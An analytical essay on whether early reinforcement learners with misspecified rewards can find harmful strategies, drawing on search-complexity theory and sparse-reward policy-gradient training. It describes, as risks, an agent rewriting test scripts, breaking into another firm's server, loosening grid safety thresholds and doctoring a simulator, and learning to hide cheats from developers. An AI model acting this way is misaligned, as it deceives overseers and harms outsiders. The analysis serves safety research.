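# Computational Limits and the Harm to Expect from Early Reward Learners with Misspecified Rewards

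## The argument that weak learners are harmless

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs using scores. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used the method on video games, robots and language models. Its best-known weakness is that a program learns whatever behaviour scores well, and scores seldom capture everything their designers care about. Many researchers in AI safety worry that a capable system could do great damage while pursuing a high score. One reply is that early, weak systems will do very little damage because the damaging strategies are too long and too improbable for them to find.

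### A software agent and its score

A reward learner is any system whose behaviour is shaped by a numerical reward, either because training reinforces what scored well or because the system itself plans for a high score. One example is a software agent that works on a company's code, with internet access and a shell, which is a text window for giving a computer commands. Its developers give it a program with twenty failing tests, small scripts that each check one thing the program should do. They let it work, then set its reward to the number of tests that pass.

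Each command, file edit or web request is an action. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trial, often called an episode or a rollout, is one attempt at the task, from the untouched code to the reward. The number of actions in a trial is its horizon, so a trial in which the agent issues fifty commands before the tests run has a horizon of fifty.

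The developers want a program that works, and the test count is only a proxy for that. Suppose that in one trial the agent repairs eighteen faults and earns 18. In another it rewrites the test scripts so that they all report success, leaves the program as broken as before, and earns 20. Training on this score favours rewriting the tests over repairing the program. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes a proxy reward $\hat{r}$, on which the system trains, from a true reward $r^*$, which would express what the designers prefer. A proxy reward is misspecified if there are outcomes $a$ and $b$ with $\hat{r}(a) > \hat{r}(b)$ but $r^*(a) < r^*(b)$. Here $a$ is the doctored test suite and $b$ is the eighteen repairs.

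Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way that lowers or ignores the true reward. It can still happen when human judges replace a test count. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw whose human supervisors rewarded it for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Patching does not fully solve the problem either. The developers can lock the test scripts, and Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can usually fix any one failure after spotting it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

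### Four grades of harm

What the agent does to cheat matters more than whether it cheats. The mildest harm is a spoiled task, where the tests pass but the program does not work and somebody has to redo the job. Local damage is worse and affects the developers' own systems, as when the agent deletes a shared database because its contents made a test fail. Serious harm to outsiders affects people who had no part in running the agent, for example if the agent broke into another firm's server to copy a finished solution.

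The highest grade of harm is catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a significant disruption of the social and political order. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives lower figures of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The harm from a doctored test suite is far below both thresholds.

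The claim that weak learners do little harm is about probability as well as severity. Clymer and colleagues point to civil aviation, where the international standard has five levels of severity and tolerates a lower likelihood at each graver level. Developers might accept an agent that spoils one task in ten. But Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative target under which a yearly chance of one in ten million is too high for an event that kills a thousand people. So an argument that is good enough to dismiss serious harm from an afternoon's experiment may be far too weak to dismiss catastrophe.

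### The premises

The argument for harmlessness seems to have no canonical statement. Its pieces lie scattered in papers on reward tampering, in work on how developers might justify the safety of their systems, and in essays on AI policy. Assembled, they run like this:

1. A reward learner shows only behaviour that it has found.
2. Seriously harmful strategies are long and specific: they take many actions, and nearly all of the actions have to be right.
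3. Such strategies earn nothing until they are complete.
4. The cost of finding a strategy by search grows exponentially with its length.
5. Early learners have small budgets for search.

Therefore one should expect little harm from early reward learners, even where the reward is badly misspecified.

It seems obvious that a learner shows only behavior it has found, since training cannot reinforce a break-in that never occurred in any trial. Planning systems face a form of the same limit. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that generates many candidate sequences of actions, uses a learned model to predict where each would lead, estimates the reward and refines its candidates. PlaNet can discard a bad plan without carrying it out, which saves real trials, but a plan that is never among the candidates does not affect what it does.

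The premise has to be loosened somewhat, because a neural network also acts in situations it never met in training. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues report, an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When the experimenters made keys outnumber boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys, even though most of them were now useless and training had never reinforced collecting surplus keys. "Found" therefore has to include whatever a policy generalizes from what it did find.

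Marklund and colleagues give a good example of how many steps must succeed for a harmful strategy to work. Their coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the outage count, and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that took random actions would hardly get started, since even writing a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that the maintainers accept takes considerable skill. The paper bases a much larger claim about competence and catastrophe on this observation.

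To gain from the break-in, the test-counting agent has to find the other firm's server, discover a flaw in it, get in, locate the solution, copy it back and adapt it to the program it is repairing. The test count rises only at the last step, so a trial that reaches the right directory scores the same as one that never begins the break-in. This is a sparse reward, one that stays at zero until a long sequence is complete. Honest repair, by contrast, earns a point for each fault fixed. The same scoring rule can therefore give partial credit for one strategy and none for another, and the argument holds only if the harmful strategies are the ones that get none.

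The expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps that have to be right, because each further step multiplies it. Small budgets, however, are a feature of particular systems and can change.

The premises cover only damage that requires a long strategy rewarded only at the end. They do not rule out corruption of the task itself, because overwriting a test script takes one or two commands and is rewarded immediately. They also do not rule out accidents, since a learner that tries commands at random may wipe a disk with a single command, even though it gets no reward for doing so.

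### What researchers said about tampering

The closest thing to this argument in the technical literature concerns reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering from gaming, in which the agent leaves that process intact and exploits a flaw in what it rewards. An agent that rewrites the test scripts is tampering, while one that writes the twenty expected answers straight into the program, so that it passes the tests and fails on every other input, is gaming. An agent can tamper in two ways. It can change the reward function, either its code or the human feedback that trains it, or it can falsify the information the reward function receives. In the paper's hypothetical example of the second, a self-driving car discovers a bug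 in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

Everitt and colleagues judged that the agents of their day "mostly lack the capability for serious tampering". They allowed one possible exception, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more likes. If the hypothesis is true, it also counts against the argument that weak learners are harmless, because each like is an immediate reward and the algorithm doesn't need to get through a long sequence of unrewarded actions first. They also expected tampering to become more common as computation and algorithms improved.

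This is a remark in an introduction. The paper does not measure how far a learner can search or define where "serious" begins. Its own example shows why the length of a tampering strategy depends on the environment. In a small grid world, the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two tiles hold the values that the reward function assigns to rocks and to diamonds, and each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. The best policy for an ordinary reward learner is to set both values to +1 and then gather everything. Changing the values takes a few extra moves on such a small grid. The software agent's test scripts are also close by, in the next folder.

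Everitt and colleagues also left open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning or can arise in other ways, noting that "competence often precedes comprehension". They sought designs in which tampering does not help the agent get more reward at any level of capability, so their approach did not depend on the agent being weak.

Other papers from the same years took a similar tone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) said that broadly acting agents could tamper with their rewards "in principle", while noting that agents already exploited bugs in video games and that the problem might grow as agents acted over longer timescales. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the known examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and left open whether good software design would prevent the problem. The assessment had changed by 2025, when *Superintelligent Agents Pose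 Catastrophic Risks* reported evidence of weak forms of tampering by leading models, though in scenarios that researchers had engineered for the purpose. Of the two things that paper says a tampering agent needs, enough intelligence to plan the actions and enough means to carry them out, only the first has much to do with search.

### A weak version and a strong one

In this argument, "early" means having few trials, little knowledge and limited tools, rather than referring to a date. A freshly initialised network with a shell and an internet connection has run no trials and knows nothing, but it has powerful tools. A base model, which has learned from a large body of data before any training by reward, may also have run no trials, but its data included many manuals. Both are early if we count only trials, which are almost the only measure used in the fifth premise.

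In the weak version of the argument, a particular current or past learner is safe for now. This is true only if no strategy that is both rewarded and gravely harmful can be found by the learner within its budget and in its actual environment. There must be no shortcut to such a strategy, no series of partial rewards leading to it, and nobody who supplies it ready-made. These are claims about one system, and people can in principle test them.

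Developers already have a similar formal argument, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. A team of testers works out how a system could cause a catastrophe and designs substitute tasks that the system would have to master first. The team then shows that the system fails these tasks, even after training on human demonstrations, and will continue to fail them as it learns during use. This last condition is demanding. The argument sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the system has used up that allowance, the developer must make a new case. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability at first and on other arguments as systems become more capable.

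An argument that a system is unable to cause a harm has to hold even if the system attempts the harm, and even after someone has shown it how. The premises about search don't establish this, because a learner that would need a billion trials to find a break-in by chance may manage one after a few demonstrations. They support only the weaker claim that the system has not found the harmful behavior.

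The strong version of the argument is that reward learners will stay safe until they are far more capable than they are now, and that there will be ample warning before that changes. This requires several further assumptions. The exponential number of trials needed must exceed growing trial budgets for years, and prior knowledge, better tools, or anything else besides trials must not shorten the search by much. The harms must also appear roughly in order of severity, the small ones must be easy to see, and developers must act on them.

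Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar point about warning. It argues that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and that a system that takes commands over-literally would fail there. This argument is more about institutions than computation, and it is somewhat persuasive, because a company that catches its agent rewriting test scripts is unlikely to put it in charge of a power grid.

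But the warning is useful only if developers can still recognise it. Ngo and colleagues think that early reward hacking may well be crude and easy to detect, and that the trouble starts when developers respond to it. A policy learns from penalties which unwanted behaviours go unnoticed. Suppose the developers penalise every rewritten test script, and the agent starts hiding the expected answers deep in a long, plausible change to the program. The developers would then catch fewer cheats, but the same would happen if the agent had become honest, so they cannot tell from the count alone which has occurred. The essay's filter also depends on agents getting access only after the reliability tests, whereas the software agent had a shell and the internet from its first trial.

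## What blind search costs

The fourth premise, that the cost of finding a strategy by search grows exponentially with its length, rests on a theorem. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, considered tasks in which every trial lasts $T$ steps and the learner has $A$ actions to choose from at each step. The tasks are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They asked how many steps a learner must take before it has at least an even chance of producing the best possible policy. One algorithm manages this in any such task within

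$$T\lceil A^T/2\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. No algorithm does much better on every task. For each algorithm there is some task on which it needs at least $T(\lceil A^T/2\rceil - 1)$ steps, which is only one trial fewer.

### One sequence among $A^T$

The upper bound comes from a crude algorithm that lists all $A^T$ action sequences, shuffles the list, tries the first half and keeps the best. In a deterministic task, a sequence that worked once will work again, and the best sequence has at least an even chance of being in the half the algorithm tried.

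The lower bound comes from a family of $A^T$ tasks that the learner can tell apart only by their rewards. Each task gives a reward of 1 for one sequence, different in each task, and 0 for all others. A failed trial rules out only the sequence tried and doesn't show whether the learner was close. Any algorithm therefore has to try about half of the sequences to have an even chance of finding the rewarded one.

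With four actions and ten steps per trial, there are about a million sequences, and the bound is about 5 million steps. With twenty steps per trial, the bound is about $10^{13}$ steps. A simulator running a thousand steps per second would take an hour and a half on the ten-step task and about 350 years on the twenty-step one.

The theorem shows that every algorithm has some task it can't feasibly solve. This doesn't imply that any particular task is hard for every algorithm, because a learner that happens to try the right sequence first finishes after one trial. So a harmful strategy can take prohibitively many trials to find, but whether a given break-in does depends on what the learner tends to try.

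### Search reach

How long a sequence can a learner expect to hit within its budget? The estimate that follows is a rough illustration from elementary probability rather than a published result. Suppose that a strategy takes $d$ specific actions and that the learner has a chance of $1/b$ of taking the right one at each step. The number $b$ is the branching factor. A learner that picks blindly among 18 actions has $b = 18$, while one that gets each step right half the time has $b = 2$, however many actions are available. If the steps are independent, a single trial succeeds with probability $b^{-d}$, and $N$ trials produce $N b^{-d}$ successes on average. Setting that average to one gives the search reach:

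$$d = \frac{\ln N}{\ln b}$$

Games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, are a standard research test and allow up to 18 actions at each step. With $b = 18$ and a billion trials, the search reach is about 7 actions. A thousand times as many trials would add only 2.4 actions.

Often more than one sequence will do. If $M$ different sequences are equally good, the average number of successes is $M$ times as large, and the reach becomes

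$$d = \frac{\ln (NM)}{\ln b}$$

This matters because Marklund and colleagues worry that a designer cannot list all the ways in which a proxy reward might fail. At $b = 18$, a million separate harmful strategies of the same length add fewer than 5 actions to the reach. It is much worse if several actions would work at every step. If any 6 of the 18 actions will do each time, then there are $6^d$ good sequences, the effective branching factor is 3, and the same billion trials reach 19 actions.

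The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, that there is no partial credit, and that the learner behaves the same way in every trial until its first success. Each assumption can fail. The formula also counts a strategy at the edge of the learner's reach as found, although the chance of at least one success there is about 63 per cent.

For grave harms, it isn't enough that a learner will probably not find the harmful strategy. Suppose a learner with $b = 18$ runs a billion trials in a year, and completing some strategy would kill a thousand people. To keep the chance of that below Buhl and colleagues' threshold of one in ten million, the strategy would have to be at least 13 actions long, almost twice the search reach. At $b = 2$, it would have to be at least 54 actions long, compared with a reach of 30.

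The protection can weaken in three ways. $N$ can grow when developers buy more compute. $b$ can shrink, for example because pretraining has already taught the learner which commands are plausible. And $d$ can shrink when a tool combines many actions into one. Changes in $b$ and $d$ tend to matter more, because $N$ enters only through its logarithm.

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) shows how much a smaller $d$ can help. It uses a toy problem called the blind cliff walk, a row of states (situations the learner can be in) with two actions in each. One action leads to the next state, and the other sends the learner over the edge and back to the start. Only reaching the far end gives a reward. Random search needs on the order of $2^n$ steps for a cliff with $n$ states, or about a billion steps when $n = 30$.

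Salimans and Chen then took one successful walk and started the learner one step from its end, so that a single right action earned the reward. Each time the learner mastered a starting point, they moved the start back one step, until they reached the beginning of the walk. The learner never had to discover more than one new action at a time. The number of steps needed became quadratic in $n$, on the order of 900 instead of a billion.

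This worked because somebody already had a solution and could restart the environment from any point along it. A simulator allows such restarts, and a copy of another firm's server might, but the live server does not.

### Why practice beats the worst case

If learning usually took exponentially many steps, reinforcement learning would hardly work. The Atari game Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a road, has three actions. The worst-case bound for learning the first 50 steps of the game is about $10^{25}$ training steps. Yet Laidlaw and colleagues found that two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, each solved it in fewer than 1.5 million. PPO adjusts a policy directly towards actions that turned out better than expected. DQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. Both explore mostly by acting at random.

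The explanation starts from the value of an action under random play, which is the average total reward from taking that action and then acting at random until the trial ends. In many tasks, the action with the highest average is also the best action for an expert. A chess beginner might choose moves this way, by having two random players finish the game many times after each possible move and counting the beginner's wins. This is a poor way to play chess, but if one move wins a queen, it will probably have the highest count.

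To turn this into a measure, the paper introduces a simple algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It has two settings, a lookahead $k$ and a number of trials $m$, and it fixes one action at a time:

1. From the current point in the task, list every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. There are $A^k$ of them.
2. For each sequence, run $m$ trials. Each trial replays the actions fixed so far, continues with the listed sequence and then acts at random to the end.
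3. Average the rewards for each sequence and find the sequence with the highest average.
4. Fix the first action of that sequence, move one step forward and repeat until all $T$ actions are fixed.

GORP needs $T^2 A^k m$ steps in total, because at each of $T$ positions it tries $A^k$ sequences, and each sequence gets $m$ trials of $T$ steps. In the earlier task with four actions and twenty steps, GORP needs 160,000 steps instead of $10^{13}$ if a lookahead of one action and a hundred trials per action are enough.

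The effective horizon $H$ combines $k$ and $m$ into one number. It is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ at which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best policy, so GORP needs $T^2 A^H$ environment steps to have that chance. The number of steps still grows exponentially, but in $H$ rather than $T$, and $H$ can be much smaller.

How much smaller depends on the reward. If only one sequence of actions is rewarded, random play after a correct first action will almost never complete the rest. In the twenty-step task it would do so about once in 270 billion trials. GORP gets only zeros and can't tell which first action is correct, so $H$ is roughly equal to $T$. If each correct action earns a point until the first mistake, a correct first action scores at least 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A few trials are enough to tell them apart, and $H$ barely depends on the length of the task.

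In a third case, the task gives the same points, but all at the end of the trial. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this does not change $H$, because GORP uses only total reward. The third premise, that harmful strategies earn nothing until they are complete, therefore needs correcting. Delaying reward does not by itself protect anyone. A strategy is hard to find when an almost complete attempt scores no better than one that never began. The software agent in the first section gets its test count only at the end of a trial, but it still scores higher for overwriting three test scripts than for overwriting two.

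### What 155 benchmark tasks show

To check whether such easy cases are common, the same researchers built a data set called BRIDGE. It contains 155 deterministic tasks from standard benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a collection of generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. For each task they enumerated every reachable state, in some cases tens of millions, to calculate the best policy and the true values under random play.

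In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest value under random play is optimal. PPO found the best policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. Whether this strategy is optimal is therefore a good but imperfect predictor of whether a standard learner will succeed. The number of steps calculated from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed, and was typically off by a factor of about 30. The worst-case bound had a correlation of 0.24 and was typically off by a factor of 70 billion.

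The two-thirds figure comes from games that people designed to be playable, usually with scores that show players how they are doing, so it doesn't measure the share of *harmful* strategies that a weak learner could find. Nobody has assembled a comparable sample of break-ins. The data set also includes tasks where the protection seems to hold. The following upper bounds on the effective horizon come from the paper's list of tasks.

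| Task | Actions available | Steps per trial | Upper bound on effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 18 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Asteroids | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Freeway | 3 | 50 | 10.2 |
| Breakout | 4 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Breakout | 4 | 100 | 87.0 |

In the ten-step version of Asteroids, the bound is no better than the full length of the trial. In Breakout, it rises from 5.4 to 87 as the trial grows from 20 to 100 steps. A learner that quickly masters a short version of a task may therefore be far from the best policy for a long one.

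However, these figures are for finding the *best* policy, and a harmful strategy only has to score well enough for training to reinforce it. In a task where only one sequence of actions earns reward, only the best policy scores that well, but in Breakout a learner can score many points without playing perfectly. A large effective horizon is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Neural networks can also learn in fewer steps than the effective horizon predicts. In the version of Pong with 30 steps, it predicts that learning will take about 5 billion steps, and GORP needed more than 80 million. PPO and DQN both took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learn to hit the ball once and then reuse the skill in later rounds, whereas GORP has to work out every action separately. If that is right, an agent can learn a long strategy made of similar parts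 in far fewer steps than its length suggests, for example by using what it learned at one login screen to get past the next.

These results are for deterministic tasks, but the real world is seldom deterministic. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance to the same 155 tasks by giving every step a 25 per cent probability of repeating the previous action. GORP then solved only 26 tasks, because it depends on returning to exactly the same state many times. The researchers also introduced SQIRL, which replaces GORP's averages with a neural network that learns to predict the eventual reward from the state and the action, and can use similar states when no two trials are alike. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO.

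SQIRL explores purely at random and then looks at most five steps ahead, so its results suggest that shallow search is also enough in many noisy tasks. SQIRL never succeeded where both PPO and DQN failed. In more than half of the noisy tasks, taking the action with the highest value under random play earned at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. Noise therefore does not restore the exponential barrier in the tasks that lacked it.

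### Searching for novelty

Random exploration wastes effort because the learner keeps no record of where it has been and so revisits the same states. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts this undirected exploration with directed exploration, which uses past experience to decide what to try next. A common method of directed exploration is to count visits to each state and give the learner a bonus reward for visiting states with low counts.

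The classic algorithm with a guarantee is R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). The learner keeps a model of its environment in which every unexplored action gives the highest possible reward. It follows the best plan under this overoptimistic model and corrects the model with what it observes. If the plan yields as much reward as predicted, the learner has found the best policy. Otherwise, it must have tried an unexplored action, which it can now mark as explored.

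A deterministic task with $S$ states and $A$ actions has only $S \times A$ combinations of state and action to cross off, and every trial that is not already optimal removes at least one. With trials of $T$ steps, Laidlaw and colleagues give the resulting bound as $S \times A \times T$ steps. For a cliff walk with 20 states and four actions, this is about 1,600 steps, compared with $10^{13}$ from the formula for blind search. The reward is just as sparse, but the search is shorter because billions of different action sequences pass through the same 20 states.

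Blind search is hopeless on the cliff walk only because it keeps no record of the states it has visited, so sparse reward alone is not enough to make search exponential. In the tasks from the proof of the theorem, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so there are more than $A^T$ states and keeping track of them does not shorten the search.

The guarantee is also weaker in noisy environments, where the learner must try an action many times before it knows what the action does. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states, but it can still be large. With 20 states, a policy whose average reward settles after 20 steps, rewards of up to 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, their formula gives about 4 trillion visits to each combination of state and action. Later algorithms have better guarantees, and practical ones act before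 their estimates are certain. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists bounds that grow with $S^2A$ for R-MAX and with $SA$ for a successor called Delayed Q-learning.

Novelty bonuses work in games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with notoriously sparse rewards, the player must climb down ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a skull to get the first key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent with a novelty bonus that learned the route to the key fairly quickly, though it later kept getting stuck in a dead end where it had once received a reward. Salimans and Chen cite scores of 3,705 and 6,600 for two other methods based on counting visits. Their own agent scored 74,500, but it had a demonstration to start from.

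R-MAX needs a finite list of states, and the learner must always recognise which one it is in. The software agent with internet access can't do this, because the state of the internet includes the contents of every server, most of which the agent can't see, and it changes while the agent is working. Even a thousand-character text file has more possible states than any learner could visit. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) treats not knowing how many states and actions there are as a separate problem.

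Brafman and Tennenholtz also note that a learner can be expected to do well only in states it can visit often enough to compare the options. They consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which every state can be reached from every other. An agent that has locked an account or deleted a backup cannot go back and try the alternative. So replacing $A^T$ with the number of states helps little here, because the number of states is no smaller than $A^T$.

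Practical methods avoid part of this problem by grouping similar states, so that a slightly different web page does not count as new. This may help an agent learn its way around a company's network. It is less clear that it would lead the agent to a break-in, since the internet has endless new things to find and hardly any of them lead to a flaw in one particular server. Directed exploration may also make accidents more likely, even where it does not help the agent find long strategies, because a learner that treats every untried command as if it would earn the maximum reward will eventually try one that wipes the disk.

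### Which strategies are needles

The fourth premise holds for strategies that resemble a needle in a haystack, where nothing short of the complete sequence makes any difference to the score. For tasks that pay only when the learner reaches a goal, Laidlaw and colleagues give a bound that makes this precise. Let $p$ be the chance that random play still reaches the goal, taken from the least promising point at which success remains possible. Then

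$$H \le 1 + \log_A \frac{\ln(2T)}{p}$$

and the number of steps grows in proportion to $1/p$. Length matters only through its effect on this probability. In a small empty grid world with three actions and trials of 100 steps, the worst-case bound is above $10^{49}$ steps. But $p$ is about 0.0014, so $H$ is at most 8.5, and a more careful calculation puts it below 1.64. That corresponds to about 60,000 steps. The goal is a long way off in the number of steps allowed, but a learner that blunders around the room has a fair chance of bumping into it.

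Montezuma's Revenge lies in between. Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting the first key as a product of five chances, one for each obstacle, and report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Laidlaw and colleagues found that ten actions were too few to earn any reward, even in a version where the game holds each action for about half a second. Guessing one exact sequence of ten actions, with 18 choices for each, would take about 3.6 trillion tries. Random play does far better because a player can waste time on a ladder and still get down, so many different sequences lead to the key.

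Applied to the break-in, this suggests counting hurdles instead of keystrokes. There are six hurdles, from finding the server to adapting the copied solution, and the agent gets no partial credit for clearing only some of them. If its chance at each were one in a thousand, success would take about $10^{18}$ trials, more than any developer will run. If the chance were one in ten, a million trials would be enough. The premise holds in both cases, since each further hurdle multiplies the number of trials needed, but the break-in is out of reach only in the first.

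The first case greatly overstates what a learner that types at random can do. A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so a billion trials are enough to hit a specific string of only four. Such a learner will not break into anything, will rewrite the test scripts only by a very lucky accident, and certainly won't repair the program. Blind search makes useful behavior as hard to find as harmful behavior. A developer who wants an agent that fixes even one fault has to start with a learner whose branching factor is much lower, and the same reduction may apply to the commands that a break-in requires.

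## Why sparse reward slows learning

Sparse reward slows learning because successes are rare and each one changes the policy only a little. Even after a learner finds a successful strategy by chance, training still has to make that strategy more probable, which it does by comparing the rewards of different trials. When nearly every trial earns the same reward, there are few differences to learn from.

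### Learning from differences

Developers who train language models by reward mostly use some variant of the policy gradient. After a trial $\tau$, the training procedure changes the network's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of change that would make the actions in this trial more probable. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The advantage $A$ is the trial's reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward of similar trials. The update therefore makes actions from above-average trials more probable and actions from below-average trials less probable, and an exactly average trial changes nothing. In the simplest version, every action in a trial gets the same advantage. If the software agent issues 49 sensible commands and then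 one that ruins the program, the update makes all 50 less probable.

A popular version for language models is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts the same problem $G$ times, and each attempt competes with the others. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the advantage of attempt $g$ with reward $R_g$ as

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. If all the rewards are equal, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. Only an optional penalty for straying from the original model can still move the policy.

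*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a small language model had got right in all of 512 attempts or wrong in all of them. During this training, the advantage vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

How often does a group contain a success at all? If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $G$ trials is

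$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

If each trial succeeds with probability $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and a group has $G$ = 16 trials, the chance that a group contains a success is about 0.16 per cent, or one group in 625. The developer therefore runs about 10,000 trials for each useful comparison. Larger groups don't reduce that number, because for small $p$ the chance is roughly $Gp$, so doubling the group size doubles both the chance and the number of trials. A group needs about 6,900 trials to have an even chance of containing at least one success.

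DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, went through 5.3 million trials in training. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, lists 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. A behaviour with a fixed chance of one in 10,000 per trial would turn up about 530 times in such a run. The break-in with six hurdles would turn up about five times if the chance of clearing each hurdle were one in ten, and almost certainly never if it were one in a thousand.

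Failed groups are common enough to trouble developers. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every attempt failed and found a correlation of −0.86 with the model's relative performance at successive points in training. Some of that correlation is unsurprising, since a weaker model fails more problems. Failed groups have still prompted a search for remedies, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including DAPO, which replaces uniform groups with fresh ones, and GRESO, which tries to predict uniform groups and skip them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that replacement takes a lot of computation, because the model must complete the extra trials before anyone knows which to discard. Its method estimates each problem's difficulty beforehand and keeps those with a moderate chance of success.

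These remedies move compute to problems the learner already solves sometimes, but they don't make rare solutions easier to find. In some cases they may also make reward hacking worse. Suppose a program is so broken that every honest repair scores zero, but one attempt in sixteen earns reward by rewriting the tests. Rewards within that group of attempts differ, so the filter keeps the group, and the learner can learn only to cheat from it.

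RL-ZVP, another method listed in *EP-GRPO*, computes an advantage from the model's uncertainty about each word, even when all rewards are equal. The policy then keeps changing, although the rewards provide no information about which changes would lead to success.

### A long plateau and a sudden rise

A small model shows how quickly a rare strategy takes over once successes occur. The derivation below uses the averaged policy-gradient update and treats training as a continuous process, as *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (2020) does for tasks with a single choice per trial.

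Suppose the agent has two options. One scores $D$ more than the other, and the policy picks it with probability $p$, starting from a small $p_0$. A softmax policy keeps a numerical preference for each option and converts the preferences into probabilities. With two options only the difference $x$ between the preferences matters, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The average reward is a constant plus $Dp$, so its slope with respect to $x$ is $Dp(1-p)$. Training moves $x$ at this rate:

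$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Dp(1-p)$$

A change in $x$ changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = Dp^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. While $p$ is small, the factor $(1-p)^2$ is close to 1, and the solution is

$$p(t) \approx \frac{p_0}{1 - Dp_0t}$$

The denominator reaches zero at $t = 1/(Dp_0)$, which is roughly when the better option takes over. With $D = 1$ and $p_0 = 1/10{,}000$, the approximation gives a wait of 10,000 time units, and the exact equation gives 10,017 for $p$ to reach one half.

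For most of that wait, $p$ barely rises. It takes the first half of the wait to go from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. It is still only about 0.1 per cent after 90 per cent of the wait and about 1 per cent after 99 per cent, then climbs to one half in the last hundredth. Progress is slow early on because each doubling of $p$ takes about the same number of successes, and successes are rarest at the start.

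Normalising advantages shortens the plateau. If groups are so large that they always contain both outcomes, dividing by the reward's standard deviation, $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, leaves $dx/dt = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The wait then falls from 10,000 units to about $2/\sqrt{p_0}$, or 200. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and nearly all other groups contribute nothing, so the wait is about $1/(\sqrt{15}\,p_0)$, or 2,600 units. With realistic groups, therefore, normalisation speeds up early learning about fourfold, and the wait is still proportional to $1/p_0$.

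Normalisation also removes the effect of $D$. Without normalisation, a cheat that raises the score by 0.05 takes twenty times as long to learn as one that raises it by 1. Normalisation gives both cheats the same size of update, provided that the group contains only two different scores, so a small gain no longer slows learning.

However, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, warn that scaling up advantages when rewards are sparse can amplify noise until exploration stagnates. Their algorithm scales down large returns and leaves small ones unchanged.

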